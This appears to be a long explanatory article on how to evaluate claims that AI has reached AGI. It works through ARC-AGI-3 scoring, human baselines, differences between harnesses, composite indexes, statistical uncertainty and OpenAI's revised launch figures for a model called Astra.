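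He is right that new results can't settle which definition to use, but they can quickly change whether AI meets a given one. According to Forrester, leading models had been scoring about 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and within six months Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness.

In the table for Astra, the definitions clearly marked "met" are all ones that earlier models had already satisfied, according to the people who apply them, so anyone who accepts one of these definitions should date AGI to before Astra. The strictest definitions are mostly marked "not tested". Much of the September argument was therefore about what "AGI" means, and most of the rest was about measurements that nobody had made. Astra's release mattered mainly for Chollet's definition, where the open question is how far the model's skill at learning new games extends to other tasks.

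### Writing the criteria down first

A launch produces a wide range of scores, and people can choose whichever supports their view unless someone has published a threshold before the release. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On launch day, an enthusiast could sincerely decide that difficult mathematics is the mark of general intelligence, and a sceptic could just as sincerely decide that it was always office work.

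The Marcus–Brundage bet is a good example of a claim stated so that it can be tested. Two people with opposite expectations agreed to its terms, which were published three years before the deadline. When the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task on proofs, they softened it in a public note before seeing whether a system would fail it. The bet's weakness is vague wording such as "Pulitzer-caliber," which judges could easily disagree about even though the terms were published early.

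Forrester's analysts also defined their terms early. In August 2025 they described a first stage, "competent AGI", and forecast it for some time between 2026 and 2030, so nobody can accuse them of writing the definition to fit Astra. But this stage only requires a system to act effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision, and many people would call such a system a good narrow tool. Setting a definition early keeps it from shifting later but doesn't make it sensible. Readers still have to ask whether they would have accepted the definition before they knew which system met it.

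An evaluator can publish the criteria in advance and still follow Ng's advice to keep the tasks secret. The public document should give the kinds of task and how the evaluator will draw them, the comparison group, the permitted harness and tools, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the judges. It should also list the results that would count against the claim, because people find those easiest to explain away afterwards.

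## Choosing a test that measures general ability

An evaluator who has published the criteria for an AGI claim still needs a test that measures what the criteria describe. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. They developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which, like general intelligence, nobody can observe directly.

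Several kinds of evidence can support a test's construct validity. A test of reasoning, for example, should cover the main kinds of reasoning, and systems that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests and on real problems that need reasoning. Scores shouldn't depend much on anything else, such as skill at formatting answers as required.

### From a high score to general intelligence

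Anyone who concludes from a high benchmark score that a system is AGI relies on several premises, usually without stating them:

1. The system earned the score under the stated conditions, on tasks that were new to it.
2. It did so by using the ability that the test is supposed to measure.
3. The tasks are a fair sample of everything that calls for that ability.
4. The human baseline (the performance of a described group of people on the same tasks) shows what people can do.
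5. A system that has this ability at a human level also has the rest of general intelligence.

If all five are true, the system has abilities as broad as a human's. Most objections to benchmark results attack one of them.

| Common objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| The questions were in the training data | 1 |
| The company chose a favourable harness | 1 |
| The system won by trial and error | 2 |
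| The puzzles are much tidier than real problems | 3 |
| The people in the study were too few, or weren't trying | 4 |
| Learning puzzles quickly is only one part of intelligence | 5 |

A low score needs fewer assumptions to count against an AGI claim than a high score needs to support one. One persistent gap in ability can be enough, though evaluators mainly need to rule out that the system failed for an irrelevant reason, such as being unable to read the screen.

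### How benchmarks usually fall short

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them down with a keyword search, a language model and finally human judgement. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark, such as how its makers defined the ability, where they got the tasks and how they scored the answers. The main shortcomings were:

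- About 22% of the papers gave no definition of what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 12% took all their questions from whatever data was easily available, and another 27% took some of them that way.
- Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

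The reviewers found a weakness in nearly every paper. Their findings depend on judgement, and when reviewers assessed a sample of 46 papers twice, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A careless choice of questions can mislead even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams that ban calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, where language models struggle. They also consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Treating a score as evidence of AGI requires a much larger inference.

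Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability they are testing, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. ARC-AGI-3 follows more of this advice than most of the benchmarks in the review. It has an explicit definition of intelligence, held-out games, a human baseline and public replays in which anyone can study the errors. It is weaker on statistics, because ARC Prize bases each result on a single run.

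### The three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which a system infers a rule from a few examples. The tasks rely only on basic ideas that people acquire early, such as that objects hold together. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that every task is unique, so memorizing answers doesn't help, and that each task has too few examples for statistical pattern-matching.

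The design worked for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, began to succeed.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, which raised the average time people took on a task from 30 seconds to about 300. A month later, o3 scored about 3%, compared with 60% for the average person, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

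ARC Prize came to believe that models were beating both versions partly through practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate new tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The model then needs little ability to adapt during the test. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC tasks as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for. The model still used the right colours in its reasoning. This is good evidence that it had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

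ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, replacing its earlier static puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. The designers banned letters, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", and checked that random play would hardly ever solve a level.

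ARC Prize has made 25 of the 135 games public. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its own competition. It designed the private games to differ from the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less.

It is unclear which set is harder. According to the technical paper, the private games are significantly more difficult, but according to ARC Prize's current testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs that the semi-private games have leaked, but that gap is hard to interpret without knowing which score should be higher.

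### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, meaning how few actions a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game compared with people. Anything that changes the state of the game counts as an action. Reasoning inside the model is free. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule for each level a system completes:

> level score = (human baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

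Suppose four people finish a level in 8, 9, 10 and 14 actions. The baseline is the upper median, which is the third-best of the four results, or 10 actions. A system that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system that takes 8 would score 156%, but ARC Prize caps the score for a level at 115%.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on, because the early levels are easy. A system that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

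ARC Prize changed this rule between the launch in March and Astra's release in September. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's result on each level, and the cap was 100%. On 14 April, the baseline became the median player's result and the cap rose to 115%, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In at least one level, a lucky early choice had determined whether a player could match the second-best result. The old cap also meant that one poor level lowered the score of a player who excelled on all the others. In the example above, the old baseline would be 9 actions, and a system that took 20 would score 20% instead of 25%.

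ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. Leading models scored below 1% at the time, so the effect on a model like Astra could be larger. The changes still can't explain much of the rise since then, because Astra's best runs used far fewer actions than the baseline. The online documentation has the current formula for recalculating scores, but the technical paper, dated 20 April, still has the old one.

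The new cap also means that a system can score 100% without matching the median human's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize says otherwise. For example, a system that earned 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game could use 18% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still get 100%.

### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The technical paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while the later article on human performance reports 458 participants. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. They had one attempt at each game and were given no instructions. After 20 minutes on a game, staff prompted them to finish, and after 30 they had to stop. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least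 two completed every level.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of the group, but a typical participant did much worse. In ARC Prize's published figures for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or about 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of fourteen solved another.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at launch that people and machines were not scored on the same scale. The 100% for humans means somebody completed every game, while a model's percentage also depends on how efficiently it played. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning the designers had picked a measure that would produce it. The complaint about the 100% is fair, but even a generous measure would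 have shown a large gap in March because the leading models were completing very few levels.

The baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck, because ARC Prize takes the median only among players who completed the level. When it says that Astra beat "the median tested human", it means the median of those who finished, which can be a very small group on hard levels. Only two people completed the last level of the public game bp35, so the baseline there is the slower of the two. The last level also has the most weight in the score.

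### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 0.37%. The table shows later scores. The spring figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the June figure from its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later ones from its *Results*.

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
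| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% |
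| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because test conditions changed over time. In June, ARC Prize revised its instructions to models after noticing that GPT and Gemini responded to the original wording differently from other models. In September, it began reporting results from a second harness, which uses each company's own method of managing a model's memory. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score came from this second harness. The *Results* list doesn't state the harness for each score.

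Even so, most of the increase is real progress. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 had already reached nearly four times the previous record in July.

The best models score near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, so it no longer separates them, but it still separates weaker models. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small model scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap suggests that the games in ARC-AGI-3 require something that the static puzzles in the first two versions don't, as ARC Prize intended.

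### What Astra's efficiency shows

ARC Prize had expected people to keep outperforming machines on action efficiency. In August 2025, its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* described "a clear divide between human-level and AI-level performance" on this measure. ARC Prize thought that even an AI that solved a game would need to explore more than a person would.

Astra proved that expectation wrong. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when run in the second harness at the model's highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize now thinks that brute-force systems still waste actions, but that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have inferred a game's rules.

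The replays suggest that Astra understood the games. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. Earlier models sometimes completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It then failed the second level, which required knowing the real rule. Astra's success on later levels is therefore better evidence of learning than a first-level win would be.

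It's unclear whether models' early scores on ARC-AGI-3, which were below 1%, reflected poor reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a November 2026 paper, argues that performance on the test depends on perception rather than planning. People see a coloured picture, while the model receives a text representation of each frame, as OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* notes. If the November paper is right, the early scores understated how well models could reason, and part of the later rise came from models reading the grids better.

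ARC Prize's technical paper rejected the explanation that models fail its games because they can't perceive the frames well enough. It based this on a harness built by researchers at Duke University, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game without changing the model. But the same harness left the model at 0% on another game, so the experiment rules out perception as the barrier only in the first game. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by giving models the same games as text and as pictures and comparing the scores.

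Action efficiency is also only one kind of efficiency. ARC Prize calls its choice to count actions and ignore computation an "opinionated decision". Astra's run at the highest setting cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Someone who thinks intelligence means learning from little experience will care about the number of actions, while someone who shares Bach's objection to heavy computing will care about the cost.

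*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that a system can be as efficient as a person without having learned the same concepts, and that humanlike efficiency doesn't define good reasoning. It proposes instead testing whether a system changes its reasoning appropriately when the task or the evidence changes. In a game, an evaluator could alter one rule between levels and watch whether the player adjusts.

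ARC Prize says a saturated benchmark isn't proof of AGI because its games have a narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal. Real problems are often messier and have no agreed end point. ARC Prize says it made this point when it launched the benchmark, before any model did well. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

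A sceptic could still accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. In April it wrote, "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human," and by its own measure Astra learned these games with fewer actions than most people who finished them. But these 55 small games are only a sample of what a human can learn. An earlier ARC Prize statement was more careful: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." Under that statement, closing the gap is necessary for AGI but not necessarily sufficient.

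The competition results are another reason for caution. The winning entry in the 2025 preview was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on a few hidden games, well above the leading language models' scores on the full benchmark the following spring. Faisal reports that the same team, Tufa Labs, won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December 2026 with 72.56%. The preview network couldn't hold a conversation or write a program, so a system can do relatively well on these games without general intelligence. ARC Prize keeps systems built for the test off its official leaderboard for this reason. A high score is better evidence of general ability when nobody prepared the model for the games, but outsiders can seldom verify this for a commercial model.

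### Composite indexes

To avoid depending on one benchmark, an evaluator can use a composite index, which combines the results of many. An index covers a wider range of abilities, and a fluke on one test affects the overall score less. But someone has to decide which tests to include and how much each one counts, and those decisions can change the ranking.

The weight given to each test can determine which model ranks higher. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A hypothetical rival that scored 80% and 65% would win by 72.5 to 69.5 if the two tests counted equally, but Astra would win by 83.6 to 76.3 if FrontierMath counted for three quarters of the total.

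The Artificial Analysis index, on which Astra initially ranked below three Anthropic models, is a weighted average of this kind. The version introduced in January 2026 combined ten tests in four equally weighted groups: agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and a general category. A model that is excellent at science but ordinary at agent tasks can therefore rank below one that is good at both.

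The research group Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index differently. It fits a statistical model to the scores of many systems on many benchmarks, and estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the results instead of choosing a weight by hand. In simplified form:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

Here A is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When A equals D, the expected score is 50%. The method can compare systems that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The best systems all score near the maximum on easy benchmarks, so hard benchmarks do more to separate them.

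These differences can lead the two indexes to rank Astra differently even if every underlying score is correct. Strong results on very hard tests can raise a model's position on Epoch's index, while Artificial Analysis gives each group of tests a fixed share of the total score. Before treating different rankings as conflicting evidence about the model, an evaluator should check which tests each index included at the time and whether both used the same version and settings of the model.

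Neither ranking can show that a system is AGI, because both compare AI systems with one another, and the best of them may still be worse than people at many things. Epoch's method also gives each system a single ability number, which poorly describes a system that is excellent at some tasks and bad at others. Any index can hide a serious gap, as GPT-5's total on the ten abilities did.

### Questions to ask of a human baseline

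An evaluator should first check which people took the test. ARC Prize's participants had varied jobs and education, but they all had to be able to get to a testing centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize didn't try to match them to the wider population. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on how AI systems handle visual tasks, compares models with 106 people recruited online for one benchmark and with 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, for another.

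The human baseline also depends on how the evaluator combines people's results. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that 1,729 online workers in an independent study averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. But for 99% of the tasks, at least one of the roughly ten workers assigned to the task solved it. A model that scores 80% is therefore better than the average worker but worse than the group's combined result. The study, *H-ARC* (2024), also simulated the scores that people who dropped out might have got, and gave optimistic and pessimistic estimates. This is more informative than leaving those people out without saying so.

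The people whose results set a test's human baseline may not be trying to do what the test measures. ARC Prize paid participants $5 for each game they solved, and some rushed through, abandoning hard games to look for easier ones. ARC Prize excluded those sessions. The bonus also didn't depend on how many actions a participant took, so participants had little reason to use fewer. The models weren't told how they would be scored either, but the baseline may still overstate how many actions people need when they are trying to use few. Paying a new group to solve the games in fewer actions would show how large the overstatement is.

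The last things to compare are the tools and time that people and models were given. ARC Prize's human participants had no scratch pad or code interpreter, whereas even the standard harness lets a model keep notes from one turn to the next. In another setup, Astra could write and run its own programs, and ARC Prize rightly treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The participants also had at most half an hour per game, while a model's thinking time doesn't affect its score. Testing people with pencil, paper and no time limit would show how much of Astra's lead comes from these differences.

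## Rerunning the test

Arguing about what a score means is of little use if nobody else can reproduce it. Outside evaluators can rerun a test with settings as close as possible to the company's to check the reported score, or change the settings on purpose to see how much the score depends on them. They should say which they did, because a lower score under different settings doesn't show that the company misreported anything.

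### The procedure

1. Get the model version that the company tested, and record its exact name, the date and how you reached it. OpenAI tested Astra in its research environment or through its API, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output.
2. Use the same version of the benchmark and the same questions.
3. Copy the harness, including the prompt, the tools, the memory and any limits on time or text.
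4. Set the same reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.
5. Allow the same number of attempts per question, and combine them in the same way.
6. Grade the answers by the same rule.
7. Run the whole test more than once, preferably on different days, and separate technical failures from wrong answers.
8. Publish the score, the spread between runs, the cost and the logs.

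A rerun can go wrong without anyone noticing. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, tried several open models through different hosting companies and found that some hosts cut answers short. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model did equally well at all three levels. Newly released models, the ones people most want tested, fared worst.

The table shows how much a score can change when the model stays the same. The Terminal-Bench figure comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the SRE-Bench figure from OpenAI, and the rest from Epoch AI.

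| What changed | Test | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Up to 11 points for GPT-5, 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Type of API | tau-bench (tasks with a simulated user) | 23 points, according to the developer MiniMax |
| Computer memory and processing limits | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 6 points |
| Four attempts instead of one | SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 11 points for Astra |
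| Prompt and sampling settings | GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | Up to 6 points, small enough to be chance |

Anthropic's engineers kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and varied only the computing resources. Under tight limits, some tasks crashed for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, while under generous limits the model could install large software packages and brute-force solutions. Anthropic recommends scepticism about any lead under three points on such tests until the set-ups are documented and matched.

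Missing details can make a discrepancy impossible to explain. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, give or take three points. Epoch attributes the gap to the settings but can't say which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch's page for FrontierMath's hardest tier, is a good example of disclosure because it prints the whole prompt, including the limit of a million tokens (word fragments) per problem and the point at which the model has to submit an answer.

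### Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra on its semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, in both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's own memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
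| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best adapter run scored 37 points more than the best standard run and cost about $7,300 less. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster overall.

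The adapter changes what information the model keeps between turns. A game takes many turns, and on each one the model reasons privately and then chooses an action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness discarded the private reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

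OpenAI's adapter changes both settings. It gives the model its earlier reasoning back on every turn, and when the conversation grows too long, it summarizes the older part instead of deleting it. OpenAI calls these settings retained reasoning and compaction. On the 25 public games, together they raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

It isn't clear why the adapter works so well with reasoning switched off, since there should then be little private reasoning to retain. Most of the gain may come from compaction, or Astra may write out its reasoning in text that the harness keeps anyway. Turning on one setting at a time would help settle this.

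Oddly, Astra also did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so this could be partly luck. Repeating those two runs would cost about $88,000 at list prices, and the whole table cost about $358,000. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve runs cost more, and the policy lists no exception that would cover them.

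### Which harness to believe

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so differences in scores reflect the models and not the software each company has built around them. The model has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

OpenAI replies that the same interface can handicap models differently. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and both ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, allow this. So a harness that discards the reasoning tests the model under conditions few users encounter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point of dispute in July was whether ARC Prize had called Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered.

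The comparison with people also favours the adapter, because the people who set the human baseline didn't forget their reasoning after every move.

A developer could use a company-specific harness to build the solution into the software. In his response to OpenAI, Chollet rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any API customer can use. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but thinks it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's adapter seems to meet these criteria. OpenAI looked for better settings because it was puzzled by Sol's score on this benchmark, but it already used both settings in its products.

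The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. This is true for developers who buy access to the model alone through the API, though they can turn on the same features. It is less true for people who pay for ChatGPT, which is also an assembled system.

The 99.9% score is more relevant to a claim about what Astra can do as people use it, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with models that ran in the standard harness. For tests of software agents, Epoch AI similarly recommends using a standard harness to compare models and the leading products to find out what AI can do at its best. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels, on its leaderboard.

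### 99.9% against 7.8%

OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, and many news stories repeated the two scores. The Next Web also repeated them and later acknowledged doing so. But Astra had used the adapter and Sol the standard harness, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness. In a footnote, OpenAI described Astra's harness but didn't mention that Sol's score came from a different one.

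Comparing 62.7% with 7.8% avoids this problem, because both scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness and its semi-private games, though ARC Prize didn't say in its post whether it changed the harness between July and September. Here Astra scored eight times as high as Sol, which is still a very large improvement in about two months.

Comparing the two models in the adapter would also be fair, but the published scores don't allow it, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% from the semi-private ones. The July claim that Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2% has the same problem, and the two models were also run in different harnesses.

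### How far a score can move by chance

Even a perfect copy of a test won't give exactly the same score. The questions are a sample of all those the benchmark's makers could have asked, and a model may answer the same question differently on another try. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, which measures the typical size of these chance variations, when each answer is either right or wrong:

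> standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, so each answer is worth about 2.3 percentage points. For a score of 88%, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 43), or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 78% to 98%.

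Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41. The percentages in OpenAI's launch table fit a total of 41. Astra's 97.6% is 40 problems out of 41, and the 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is 36.

A lead of nearly ten points is therefore a lead of four problems. Suppose Astra solved everything that Fable did, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four problems, and the same model would solve all four one time in eight. The result is therefore weak evidence that Astra is better at this kind of mathematics.

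A paired comparison looks at how two models did on each question instead of comparing only their averages. It usually detects smaller differences, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. Averaging each model's results over several attempts at every question also helps. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for a programming test with 164 questions. Two models that each solve about half of the questions need to be 11 points apart before the difference is statistically significant. With both methods, 2 to 4 points can be enough.

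Averaging repeated runs, however, can't make up for having few questions. In one of Miller's examples, unlimited repetition removes two thirds of the variance, and the rest comes from the choice of questions. Averaging can also hide how unstable a model is on individual problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on an earlier version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. The model solved six problems in each run, but not the same six, and solved eight across both. An evaluator could honestly report 13% for one attempt or 17% for two.

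The simple formula for standard error can understate the uncertainty when questions are related. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times what the formula gave. Each ARC-AGI-3 game similarly has several levels, and a player who misunderstands the game will probably fail most of them. If each of the 55 games counts as one observation, Astra's score of 62.7% has a standard error of at most about 6.5 points, which is far too small to account for its lead over Sol or the gap between the harnesses.

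Companies can also benefit from chance by reporting the best of several runs. OpenAI says its launch scores are "the maximum at any effort". The six adapter runs average 98.3%, so reporting 99.9% makes little difference here, but the same practice could determine which of two closely matched models scores higher.

### Figures that changed after the launch

OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, then took it down and reposted it with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The last column combines what she found the next day with a later version of the post.

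| Figure | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5%, with a footnote |

Astra's score on a coding test also rose, from 57.7% to 57.9%. Some changes helped competitors. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark, and Sol's higher exploit score made Astra's improvement look smaller.

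OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. It also said the withdrawal of the post was unrelated to the benchmark figures, but that it couldn't disclose the reason. Earlier it had blamed a software bug and then an internet outage.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document on Astra gave hardly any detail about the hallucination test and left out the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the updates, because the model version, harness and grading are usually still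 changing in the final days before launch. He wants companies to explain what they changed whenever they revise a score.

If the hallucination test had only 100 questions, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 2 points, and a drop to 2% could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and chance would be a poor explanation. But both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their old values, which looks more like somebody switching between two sets of results, perhaps with different grading, than like chance. It doesn't look like successful benchmaxxing either, since OpenAI went back to the worse numbers.

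OpenAI also gave two explanations for the exploit scores. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. In a later footnote, it attributed the 5.5% to a limit on the number of turns, which it said real customers wouldn't face, and gave 11.5% as the result when Sol hit fewer limits. Both explanations may be true, but readers can't tell from them which score describes the product.

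Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score probably rose from 98.6% in the advance draft to 99.9% in the published post because OpenAI switched to the better of two runs. The figures match ARC Prize's adapter scores at maximum and high effort, respectively. If so, the 99.9% was ARC Prize's own measurement from the start, which would make it more trustworthy than a company's internal result, but nobody else has repeated it.

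Chen's proposal would have prevented most of the confusion. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how it can work. When Epoch corrected two problems, it listed the models whose scores were affected, adjusted those scores and raised the benchmark's version number. Until companies do the same, evaluators should save a dated copy of any page whose figures they plan to check.

### o3 and Llama 4

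OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a great deal of computing power per question. Models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath result for the model, which Candid.Technology put at about 10%.

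Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power. OpenAI may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290. The model had changed too. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released version for cost and speed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that ARC Prize independently found the released o3 clearly weaker than the preview it had tested in December.

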